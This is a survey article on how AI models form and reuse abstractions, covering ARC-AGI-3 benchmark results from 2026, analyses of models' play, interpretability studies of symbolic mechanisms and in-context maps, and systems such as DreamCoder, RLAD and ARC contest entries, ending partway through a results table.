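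Later levels also count for more: level 2 is worth twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so an AI that completes only the first level at human speed scores 1/21, or about 5%. Completing the first three levels at that speed earns 6/21, or 29%, but taking twice as many actions reduces this to 7%. A model with a low score may therefore have completed several levels, and it can quadruple its score by solving the same levels in half as many actions.

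### From under 1% to 100%

All four frontier models that ARC Prize tested at launch scored below 1%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better that spring. By November, several models scored close to the maximum.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
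| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October–December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November–December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November–December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

These scores are for the 55 semi-private games. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had beaten before, so its gain did not come only from speed.

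For the last three models, the higher scores come from ARC Prize's running list of results and the lower ones from Faisal's report on the December announcement. ARC Prize does not name the setup in that list. Its figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match Faisal's for the setup that keeps reasoning, and the Fable figure probably comes from a similar setup.

The scores on ARC Prize's list also suggest that skill at static puzzles isn't enough to do well on interactive ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, score similarly on ARC-AGI-2 (83.9% and 81.7%), but they score 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. A difference in setup could explain part of that gap, though probably not all of it.

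The best models now do better than most people by this measure. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, far below the 90% or more that Alberto gives for people. But the score counts only moves in the game, so a model can think for as long as its developers are willing to pay. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% cost about $18,800, or $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved.

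### What the models wrote while playing

ARC Prize publishes the reasoning that models write as they play. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare it with the reasoning in 160 runs, and checked the findings by hand.

In the most common failure, a model identified an action's effect but not its purpose. In the game cd82, the player must copy a target picture by turning a container the right way and then pouring paint. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotates the container by its fourth step and the key that pours paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two into a plan. Models also misidentified new games as familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball.

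Winning a level could strengthen a wrong theory of the game's rules. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions with the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets.

Opus 4.7 tended to fail by settling on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 struggled to settle on any. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect but kept considering Tetris, Frogger and Pong as possible explanations. It had plenty of abstractions to draw on but could not use what happened in the game to choose between them.

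Single runs are weak evidence, and ARC Prize's accounts sometimes conflict. ARC Prize reported in its spring analysis that Opus 4.7 recognised the mirrored movement in ar25 by its fourth step. But in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it reported that Opus 4.7 used 136 actions on that level and never stated the rule. The two accounts may describe different runs. The same post reports that Opus 4.8 worked out the rule by the fifth frame and completed the level in 24 actions, although it later pursued a wrong sub-goal.

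The Decoder reports that Opus 5 was the first model that ARC Prize had seen translate games into algebra. It wrote equations for reflection, which in one dimension take the form

position of image = 2 × position of mirror line − position of shape.

With the line at column 31 and the shape at column 20, the image is at column 2 × 31 − 20 = 42. If the line moves to column 33, the player only has to replace 31 with 33 to find the image at column 46. MindStudio, a software company, recounts an example from ARC Prize in which Opus 5 wrote such an equation and extended it to two dimensions a few hundred actions later.

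ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra wrote down game mechanics as logical rules and devised its own shorthand to track the state of the game and plan moves. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. R&D World adds that it used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average, in a run at maximum effort with its reasoning kept.

Explicit rules could explain this efficiency, because a player who can calculate the result of a move doesn't need to try it. But the shorthand may also be a by-product of understanding the game. Researchers could test this by comparing how many actions the model needs with and without the shorthand.

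### Memory between moves

The gap between the two columns of scores comes from the harness, the software that passes each frame to the model and returns its action. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI criticized the official harness for discarding its model's private reasoning after each move and keeping only the record of moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see at most about the last 42 frames.

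OpenAI changed two general settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and summarised old history instead of losing it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the higher score with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score came from the harder semi-private games. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

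ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built one around a few public games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that this harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The gain apparently depended heavily on human knowledge of particular games, which OpenAI's settings do not contain. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that the organization would accept general settings available to every customer, though he saw "a potential parity issue" if each company used different ones. ARC Prize now publishes results for both setups.

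The setup that keeps a model's reasoning between moves is the fairer test of whether it can learn new rules, because a person learning a game remembers why they pressed the last key. The standard harness also tests whether the model can leave itself good notes, which is a useful but different skill. In ARC Prize's tests with that harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. With its reasoning kept, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium up. More thought per move apparently helped when the model had to rebuild its understanding, although the scores with reasoning kept left little room for improvement.

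Lost memory may also explain some of the failures in spring. On the second level of ar25, Opus 4.7 discovered at step 227 that the mirror line could move, then began inventing rules about punching holes, possibly because it had forgotten the discovery. But memory doesn't explain the whole rise in scores, since GPT-6 Astra did better on the harder games with the standard harness than GPT-5.6 Sol did on the public games with its reasoning kept.

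### Practice on similar games

Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC Prize had published the format and the 25 public games. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. The Decoder suggests it could have had people label good moves and mistakes in similar puzzles, or used reinforcement learning to reward exploration and planning. ARC Prize calls this sort of preparation domain-specific overfitting. It tries to discount systems prepared specially for ARC-AGI-3, but it can't inspect a company's training data.

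The best outside check on Opus 5 is Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. It can't have learned them from how the game responded to its moves, so it must have recognised the type of game. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8.

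Ning says that this pattern fits training on games of the same kind, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Making a good guess before the first move is a form of transfer, and people who have played many games do it too. The weak result on the unfamiliar combination is more worrying, because it suggests that Opus 5 had become familiar with common mechanics more than it had learned a general skill at finding rules. But one game is weak evidence, and on ARC-AGI-3 Opus 5 scored far below the models released that autumn. Running those models on Witness would show whether their near-perfect scores carry over.

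Faisal reports that the best entry in the offline contest scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, which makes leaked games a less likely explanation for the progress. But practice on public or artificial games could have helped that entry too.

### Acquired rules and invented notation

A model that works out how ar25 behaves learns a rule that nobody described to it, using evidence from the game. On the scale of novelty, this is acquisition. It demands more than an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle because the model has to decide which evidence to collect. ARC Prize deliberately builds the games from familiar ideas, so a sceptic can again reply that this is only recombination. But a model that knows about mirrors still has to discover that this game uses one and how it interacts with everything else on the screen.

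Astra's shorthand is closer to invention. The model devised it during play, without getting it from the prompt, and it apparently helped with later moves. But programmers often give short names to states and write rules as logic, so Astra had probably learned the general method in training and invented only a vocabulary suited to one game. The shorthand resembles the macros that Abdulsalam and colleagues' small model formed, which were useful new units made from known parts.

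The abstractions have to last from level to level, because later levels build on earlier ones. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure whether they last after a game ends. With the standard harness, a model keeps its notes only for the current game, and its weights don't change. Human testers had an advantage because they played about nine games in a session and could take general lessons from one to the next.

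Saved notes may carry lessons from one model to another. Agno, which sells tools for building agents and so has a commercial interest in the result, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on its own and 96.42 with GPT-5.6's notes. But notes on a game can record the winning moves as well as the rules, so the gain doesn't show that Gemini received a reusable abstraction. A better test would give Gemini notes from one game and have it play another that uses the same mechanic but needs different moves.

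### The plan for ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that the model is AGI. Every game in ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. In September, ARC Prize said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and other AI systems.

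Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to measure an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), also describe the subject of ARC-AGI-4 as open-ended innovation.

That would move the series from testing acquisition to testing invention. In ARC-AGI-3, a program can detect a win and count the moves, but ARC-AGI-4 will need a way to recognise useful ideas that its designers didn't foresee. One option is to measure whether an idea reduces the work on later tasks.

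## What is found inside the models

Beger and colleagues had models explain their solutions to ConceptARC puzzles and found that a model can reach a right answer by a rule nobody intended. Researchers who have a model's weights can examine the computation that produced an answer instead of relying on the model's explanation.

### Reading a state and changing it

While a language model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, called an internal state or representation, and updates it at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers and the model has 32 layers. A single number is rarely meaningful by itself, so researchers look for patterns across many prompts. They can check whether prompts that share a rule produce similar states, or train a probe to predict a quantity from the states, as Liu and colleagues did with the force of gravity. They can also compress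 the states to two dimensions and plot them.

These methods show what information a state contains, but the model may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers change the state while the model is running and check how the answer changes. They can switch off part of the network (ablation), copy a state from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another (patching), or push a state in a chosen direction (steering).

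McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, edited a network's state after it processed "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". They moved "clever" from the doctor's position to the lawyer's, and the network behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

They could make this edit because they had a formula for how a state combines words with their positions. If a model only added up the lists for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", it would get the same total for "dogs chase cats". The formula avoids this by multiplying the list for each item by a list for its role, then adding the results. In a simple case, the letters A and C have the values 1 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are [1, 0] and [0, 1]. The pair CA becomes 3 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1] = [3, 1], while AC becomes [1, 3].

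In a real network the lists are much longer, and a further step stretches and rotates the result, which makes the pattern hard for a person to see. McCoy and colleagues found this kind of structure in seven language models. When they replaced a network's own states with ones calculated from their formula, its behaviour hardly changed. The formula also worked for combinations they had left out when fitting it, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. The networks therefore seem to combine words and roles systematically, which would help with recombination. However, the researchers chose tasks with an obvious structure, so the formula may fit less well on other tasks.

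### Completing a pattern in three stages

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced how models complete a simple pattern. A typical prompt has two finished examples and an unfinished one, all made of random word fragments:

```
iac     ilege   iac
ptest   yi      ptest
ks      ixe     ?
```

The pattern is A B A, so the answer is "ks". If the examples had followed A B B, it would be "ixe". Knowing which fragments usually occur together doesn't help, because the researchers chose them at random. Llama-3.1-70B got 95% of such problems right, apparently in three stages, each of which relies on a different set of attention heads:

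1. **Tokens become variables.** In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third fragment of each example with the earlier ones. The second "iac" matches the first fragment, so the heads mark it as an A. They mark the second "ptest" as an A too.
2. **The model completes the pattern.** In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads collect the marks from the ends of the finished examples. Both are A, so the heads predict another A.
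3. **The variable becomes a token again.** In the late layers, retrieval heads find the fragment that A stands for in the unfinished example, which is "ks".

To test the first stage, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts in which the same fragment ends an example but has a different role. For example, "iac" is A in "iac ilege iac" and B in "ilege iac iac". They copied the output of certain heads at that position from the second prompt into the first, without changing the words. The model's preference shifted from "ks" towards "ixe", so the output must have included the fragment's role. If it had recorded only the fragment, copying it would have made no difference.

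Switching off the most important heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers switched off the least important heads in the same layers, they had to switch off nearly all of them to reduce the probability as much.

The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs also contain some information about the particular fragment. But a probe trained to tell A B A from A B B on one set of fragments was more than 98% accurate on a completely different set.

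All nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families had the three kinds of head. The four versions of GPT-2 did badly on the task and showed no clear sign of symbol abstraction heads. The same three stages appeared in letter-string analogies and in word puzzles about synonyms and antonyms, but the word puzzles often depended on different heads. Training seems to have produced the same strategy several times rather than a single general-purpose symbol processor.

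Completing A B A with random fragments counts as transfer on the scale of novelty, because ordinary text is full of repetition. Boix-Adserà and colleagues had proved that a transformer can learn such relations, and the three stages show how large trained models compute one of them.

### What makes the mechanism emerge

In November 2026, Li and Webb reported in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* that they had trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of pattern. Each prompt had one finished example and one unfinished one. To test whether a network used an abstract role, they calculated its average state at the end of A B A examples and at the end of A B B examples, then swapped one for the other in new prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts in which the network's answer changed to the one the other rule would give.

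| What varied | Least variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Different tokens | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens that always had the same role in training | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

Networks trained on only 200 examples memorised them and failed on new prompts. Networks trained with few tokens solved new prompts, but without the symbolic mechanism. They relied on a statistical shortcut based on individual tokens. For instance, if a token has only ever been an A, a network can use that fact and ignore the example. When Li and Webb reversed the tokens' roles, these networks failed.

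Networks with 50 or 100 tokens did become symbolic if training continued long after they had solved the task. With 50 tokens, a 12-layer network took about 6.5 times as long to develop the symbolic mechanism as to reach 95% accuracy. A two-layer network with half a million weights took longer to solve the task, but by then its flip rate was 96%. Li and Webb suggest that this network was too small for the shortcut. This is some evidence for Aenugu's view that limited resources push a learner towards abstraction.

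The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed, one at a time, three features of the transformer that seem useful for handling symbols, and the flip rate stayed between about 90% and 100%. Even a plain network with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, although it took about twice as many training steps as a transformer. Variety had a similar effect on a task in which the network had to remember which attribute belonged to which name (given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", it should output "tall").

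Li and Webb tested the plain network on new combinations of tokens from the training vocabulary, so its result doesn't contradict Boix-Adserà and colleagues' proof that fully connected networks fail on symbols that never occurred in training. Attention may still be necessary when the symbols themselves are new.

Marcus and others have argued that a network needs built-in machinery for symbols to reason abstractly as people do. These experiments are good evidence against that claim for simple relations, because ordinary training on varied data was enough. Marcus and others may still be right that abstract reasoning requires symbols of some kind, since the models that did well in Yang and colleagues' study had the mechanism and GPT-2 did not.

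The small networks reproduced only the first of the three stages found in large models. They applied the rule to the unfinished example differently, by gradually rotating their internal states. Training also used the same few rules throughout, so the experiments don't show whether a trained network can form a new abstraction when a task requires one.

### Puzzles grouped by operation

ARC-style puzzles require a larger range of rules. Mondorf and colleagues used their puzzle generator to build ConceptARC-100, a collection of 1,600 new tasks, 100 for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts. The generator combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. For example, if the layout is a hollow yellow rectangle among small red markers, "recolour whatever is inside the rectangle" gives a task about inside and outside, and "recolour whatever is above this object" gives one about above and below.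 The researchers checked every task by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

Of the eight reasoning models tested, all with downloadable weights, Qwen3.5-27B did best, with 63.5% of the test grids right, followed by Gemma-4-31B with 58.0%. Qwen3.5-27B scored 83% on tasks about the centre of a grid or object but only 40% on ordering, 36% on "same or different" and 33% on counting.

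Each task has three examples and ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one grid in 93% of tasks but all ten in only 23.2%, and no other model did better. It solved about 63.5% of grids overall. If those successes had been spread at random, it would have solved all ten grids in about 1% of tasks (0.635¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). If it had solved either all or none of the grids in each task, it would have solved all ten in about 63.5%. The model therefore seems to have a reliable rule for some tasks and a partial or badly executed one for many others. A single wrong cell makes a grid count as wrong, so some failures may be slips in carrying out the right rule.

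Having so few examples was also a serious obstacle. A network with 18 million weights, trained only on the three examples from each task, solved all ten grids in 2% of tasks. When Mondorf and colleagues trained it on 24 examples per task, it did so in 58.3%, well above any of the reasoning models. The study did not include the leading commercial models, so it can't show how consistently they apply a rule.

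The researchers then examined the models' states at the end of the third example, when a model has all the information it will get about the rule. They measured how often two tasks with the same label were closer together than two with different labels (50% is chance). In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, tasks with similar layouts were closest. In later layers, tasks grouped mainly by operation, such as recolouring, moving or removing objects.

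| Label | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 | Small network trained on the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Concept, such as "inside and outside" | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| How the task selects objects | 57.7% | 54.8% |

Any visual resemblance between tasks with the same operation explains little of the result. When the researchers compared only tasks with similar-looking grids, the figure for operations fell by less than two points.

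The models thus represent something that many different rules share, but not mainly the concepts that people used to sort the puzzles. They may still have a concept of "inside", since within one of the small network's clusters, tasks about objects inside a region formed a separate group from tasks about objects outside it. Mondorf and colleagues point out that they only read the states without changing them. Moving a state from the "recolour" cluster to the "remove" cluster would show whether the model relies on this grouping to produce an answer.

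### Maps learned from a prompt

The states described so far reflect what a model learned in training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested whether a prompt alone can create a new structure. They arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid, and generated a string of words by repeatedly moving to a random neighbour. Llama-3.1-8B received only this string. After several hundred words, it mostly predicted words that were next to the current one on the grid, and a plot of its states for the 16 words resembled the grid.

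When researchers put the days of the week in a new circular order, the model learned to follow it. The usual order still dominated the model's internal states, and the new order appeared alongside it as a weaker pattern.

The model appears to have learned a map that was not in its training data. But Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offers a simpler explanation. Language models contain induction circuits, which copy from earlier text. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" after the next "apple". Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so the model can give a valid answer by copying, without a map. Switching off the 32 attention heads most involved in copying cut accuracy from about 90% to 40%, while switching off 32 random heads cut it only to about 85%.

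The map could be a by-product of the same circuits, which mix each word's state with that of the word before it. Arditi gave 16 words random lists of numbers, then added to each word's list the average of its neighbours' lists. One round of this produced a grid. However, this mixing doesn't explain why the grid appears in the real model only after a long stretch of text.

Later experiments suggest that the model uses the map to some extent. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Jack Ransome, 2026) reports that removing the part of the state that contained the map lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random part of the same size made no difference.

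Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring and found maps of both in the model's states at the same time. Copying a state from a grid prompt into a ring prompt made the model favour grid neighbours, including pairs of words that were never neighbours in the ring prompt. They conclude that the model both copies and infers structure. The claim that it infers structure is less certain, because those pairs had probably appeared in the grid prompt, so the copied state could already have contained an answer from an induction circuit. The steering experiment is better evidence because it used an average over many other prompts. Steering produced about 45% of the full shift towards the grid, but had much less effect on pairs absent from the ring prompt.

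Models can form a map from a prompt and still struggle to use it for a new task. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models a walk followed by pairs of words that illustrated a rule, such as "go two places down", then asked them to apply the rule to another word. Four open-weight models got at most about 40% right, even though their states contained the map. Some scored above 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so most of the difficulty was in using the map they had formed. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation "inert".

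Reasoning models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much better when the words lay along a line but failed almost completely on grids. Both Gemini models in the study solved the grid tasks nearly perfectly when given the coordinates. These results may not hold for current models, which can work out how an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game behaves and use that knowledge on later levels. But the results show that finding a new structure in a model's states doesn't establish acquisition, since the model may be unable to use it.

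### One picture, two internal descriptions

In 2025 Akarsh Kumar, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues argued that standard training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. A representation is fractured if the network stores one idea as several unconnected pieces, and entangled if it mixes things that should vary separately. A network with such representations could give correct outputs but still be bad at building on what it has learned.

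The evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture by calculating the colour at each point. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose pictures they liked and the software made random variations of them. The researchers used standard training to get other networks to draw the same pictures. The outputs were almost identical, but the networks responded very differently to changes in their weights. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth. In the conventionally trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that made little sense.

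This clearly shows that a network can produce a perfect output despite a poor internal description, much as Vafa and colleagues' model predicted orbits without a law of gravity. It is weak evidence about large language models. A network that only has to draw one skull gains nothing from representing the mouth as a separate part, whereas a Picbreeder network descends from a long line of different pictures. Li and Webb's results suggest that more varied training might remove much of the fracturing. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that fracturing also occurs in large models. Testing this would require changing one concept inside such a model and measuring what else changes.

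### Chess concepts new to grandmasters

The best evidence that a trained network can contain useful concepts that people lack comes from AlphaZero, which is a chess program rather than a language model. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its internal states for concepts by comparing the lines of play it preferred with the ones it rejected. Each concept was a direction in those states.

The researchers kept only concepts that passed two tests. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that examples of it helped another network choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions. It also had to capture something in AlphaZero's games that human games didn't contain.

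Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried again with new positions. All four did better the second time. With so few players and no comparison group, some of the improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. But practice seems unlikely to explain all of it, because the session was short and the players had already spent years studying chess.

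On the scale of novelty, these concepts count as inventions, because AlphaZero learned them from only the rules and the results of its own games, without a body or human examples. But chess gives a learner exact rules, unlimited practice and a clear result after every game, which few other subjects offer. Mathematics with a proof checker comes close, so researchers could try the same experiment there. They would extract a concept from a language model trained on formal proofs, teach it to mathematicians through examples, and measure whether the mathematicians could then prove theorems they could not prove before.

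## Systems built to form and reuse abstractions

AlphaZero formed its chess concepts as a by-product of learning to win. Some researchers instead give a system a separate part to propose, test or store abstractions. They can then remove that part and measure how much worse the system performs. If performance drops only a little, the system didn't need a separate mechanism for those tasks.

### DreamCoder's loop

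Much of the later work borrows from DreamCoder, a program that Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021. It starts with a few primitives and a set of practice problems, then repeats three steps:

1. It searches for programs that solve the problems, and a neural network guides the search by guessing which functions will help.
2. It looks for patterns that the successful programs share. If naming a pattern reduces the total description length, the pattern joins the library as a new function.
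3. It trains the neural guide on the problems it has solved and on "dreams", which are random programs built from the current library. Running such a program produces a practice problem with a known solution.

Suppose DreamCoder has solved "remove the zeros from a list" and "keep the numbers above 5". Both programs go through a list and keep the items that pass a test, so DreamCoder stores this pattern as a function. In the next round, "keep the even numbers" needs only that function and a test for evenness, so the search finds it much sooner. Later functions can call this one.

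In one experiment, DreamCoder received data from 60 physical laws and formulas, with arithmetic and general list operations as its primitives. It first built operations on vectors, then a general form for laws in which a force weakens with the square of the distance. These count as small inventions on the scale of novelty, because neither the primitives nor the data contained them as ready-made units.

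Ellis and colleagues also tested versions of the system without the library or without the guide. In most domains, the full system solved more unseen problems than either reduced version. This is good evidence that a system needs to form abstractions if it starts with few primitives and has to search for everything else. It is weaker evidence about language models, which start with thousands of named functions and techniques from their training data.

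### One model writes hints for another

*RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. It trains one model to write a short abstraction for each mathematics problem, which serves as a hint, and another model to solve the problem using that hint.

One problem is to find the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The hint is to describe each divisor by the powers of its prime factors. Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², the divisor 45 = 3² × 5 becomes (2, 1). The least common multiple is 2025 exactly when the set has a number divisible by 3⁴ and a number divisible by 5², which makes the sets much easier to count.

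The training works as follows:

1. A stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, writes the first hints by summarising several attempts at a problem. The researchers discard hints that give away the answer or don't raise the success rate.
2. The hint writer learns to imitate the remaining hints.
3. The researchers then reward the hint writer according to how often the solver succeeds with its hints.
4. The solver practises with and without hints but earns a reward only when it has one, so it has a reason to use them.

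The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, for a solver with 1.7 billion weights. DAPO is a standard reinforcement learning method.

| Solver's training | No hint | With a hint (average over four) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.8% | 36.3% |
| DAPO | 37.9% | 34.9% |
| RLAD | 38.0% | 42.5% |

Hints made the DAPO solver worse, so the gain depends on training a solver to use them. Without hints, the RLAD solver was no better than the DAPO solver, so most of its advantage on this test came from the hints. The paper's headline claim of a 44% average improvement over DAPO doesn't match these scores. Going from 37.9% to 42.5% is a 12% improvement, or little more than one extra problem out of the 30 on AIME 2025.

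Qu and colleagues also generated 256 solutions per problem in two ways, either without hints or with 16 solutions for each of 16 hints. With hints, at least one solution was right for 71% of the problems, compared with 65% without. The two methods use about the same amount of compute because the hints are short. This supports the claim that hints make a solver try more varied approaches than extra attempts alone do.

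The hints also raised the accuracy of o4-mini from 80% to 86%. The weaker model that wrote them had learned from o4-mini how to write hints, which complicates Qu and colleagues' description of this result as a weak model helping a stronger one. Describing divisors by their prime powers is a textbook method, so this example is transfer. The system writes new hints for every problem instead of keeping a library, although practice may improve the hint writer's general skill.

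AbstRaL, by Silin Gao and colleagues (2025), rewards a model for reducing a word problem to its abstract form. For "Ann buys 6 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 5", the model replaces the numbers with symbols and writes *a* × *b* − *c*. A separate program then puts the numbers back and gets 67. The reward depends on whether the final answer is right and how closely the expression matches a reference solution.

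AbstRaL trains models to replace the numbers in a problem with symbols. The trained models lost much less accuracy when researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems, and reinforcement learning taught the skill better than imitation alone. This is evidence that an explicit abstract form helps with transfer. However, the researchers chose that form, so the models didn't have to discover that symbols could stand for numbers.

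### Adding concepts inside the network

In *Recursive Concept Evolution for Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chaudhry (2026) argues that a trained model reasons within a fixed set of internal directions, so it can't represent an abstraction that those directions don't cover. His system, RCE, adds "concepts" to Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, without changing the model's own weights.

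RCE first checks whether the model has difficulty predicting the next token, by dividing the model's uncertainty by the most likely token's lead over the second most likely. If the result is high, a small network proposes new concepts, each consisting of 16 directions in the model's internal state of 4,096 numbers. RCE keeps a concept only if its benefit outweighs its description length. It merges concepts that work well together and removes those it rarely uses.

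An active concept strengthens the part of the internal state that lies along its directions. Suppose the state has just two numbers, and the concept has direction [1, 0] and strength 0.5. The concept increases the first number by half, so [3, 4] becomes [4.5, 4]. The state [0, 4] doesn't change, because it has no component in that direction.

With a fixed strength, the RCE step can be reversed to recover the original state exactly, so it adds no information that the state lacked. This is a problem for Chaudhry's claim that RCE constructs new abstractions. RCE could still help by strengthening a faint signal that later layers would otherwise miss, which would make better use of what the model already represents.

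Mistral-7B's reported score on ARC-AGI-2 rises from 12.4% to 28.0%, a gain of 15.6 points, which is within the paper's claimed range of 12 to 18. The best competing method reaches 19.7%. The score drops to 14.6% without the description-length test and to 23.1% without merging. If these figures are right, they are strong evidence that selecting compact concepts improves performance.

The starting score is hard to believe, however. In the 2025 ARC Prize contest, MindsAI came third with 12.64%, using a heavily engineered system that trained on every puzzle. If the starting score is right, an unmodified general model from 2023 would have nearly matched that system, and with RCE it would have beaten the 2025 winner. The test sets differ, but that seems unlikely to explain such high scores. Chaudhry also labels the scores for two other models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B, as "projected" from the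 Mistral results, so they don't independently confirm those results. Until someone reproduces the Mistral result, it is weak evidence that language models need such a mechanism.

### What ARC contestants built

ARC Prize (2025) called refinement loops the central theme of that year's progress. In a refinement loop, a system proposes a solution to a puzzle, tests it on the puzzle's examples, and uses the mistakes to improve the solution. The systems differed in what they refined.

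| System | What the loop improves | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Berman | Instructions in plain English | 79.6% | 29.4% |
| Eric Pang | Python programs, with a growing library | 77.1% | 26.0% |
| SOAR | Programs and the model that writes them | 52% | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model | An answer grid, using a network with 7 million weights | 45% | 8% |
| CompressARC | A tiny network trained on a single puzzle | 20% | 4% |

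Pang's system, which has a library of programs, is the closest to DreamCoder. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists it beside Berman's, which has no library. Both used the language model Grok-4. Pang's scored about three points lower on each test but cost roughly a third as much per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1, at $2.56. The library may have saved money, but Berman's system scored slightly higher without one.

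SOAR keeps DreamCoder's search and trained guide but not its library. A language model writes and repairs programs, then trains on its own attempts. It can train even on a failed program, because that program correctly solves a different puzzle, one whose answers are the program's outputs. The model's weights hold whatever SOAR learns from one puzzle and uses on the next.

CompressARC tries to solve each puzzle by looking for the shortest description of its grids, since a short description has to use the rule they share. It trains a network of 76,000 initially random weights on that puzzle alone, and the network then fills in the missing grid. CompressARC shows that compression alone can find some rules, but it starts over on each puzzle, so it never reuses them.

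NVARC won the 2025 contest with a score of 24.03%, relying on synthetic puzzles and test-time training. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes a model with at most 4 billion weights that learned from 3.26 million altered copies of puzzles and then trained again on each test puzzle. Nguyen and Trinh measured which changes helped this model and two larger ones within the contest's limits of four GPUs and twelve hours.

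| Model | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC's model | Further training on 1,920 real ARC tasks | 29.0% | 31.7% |
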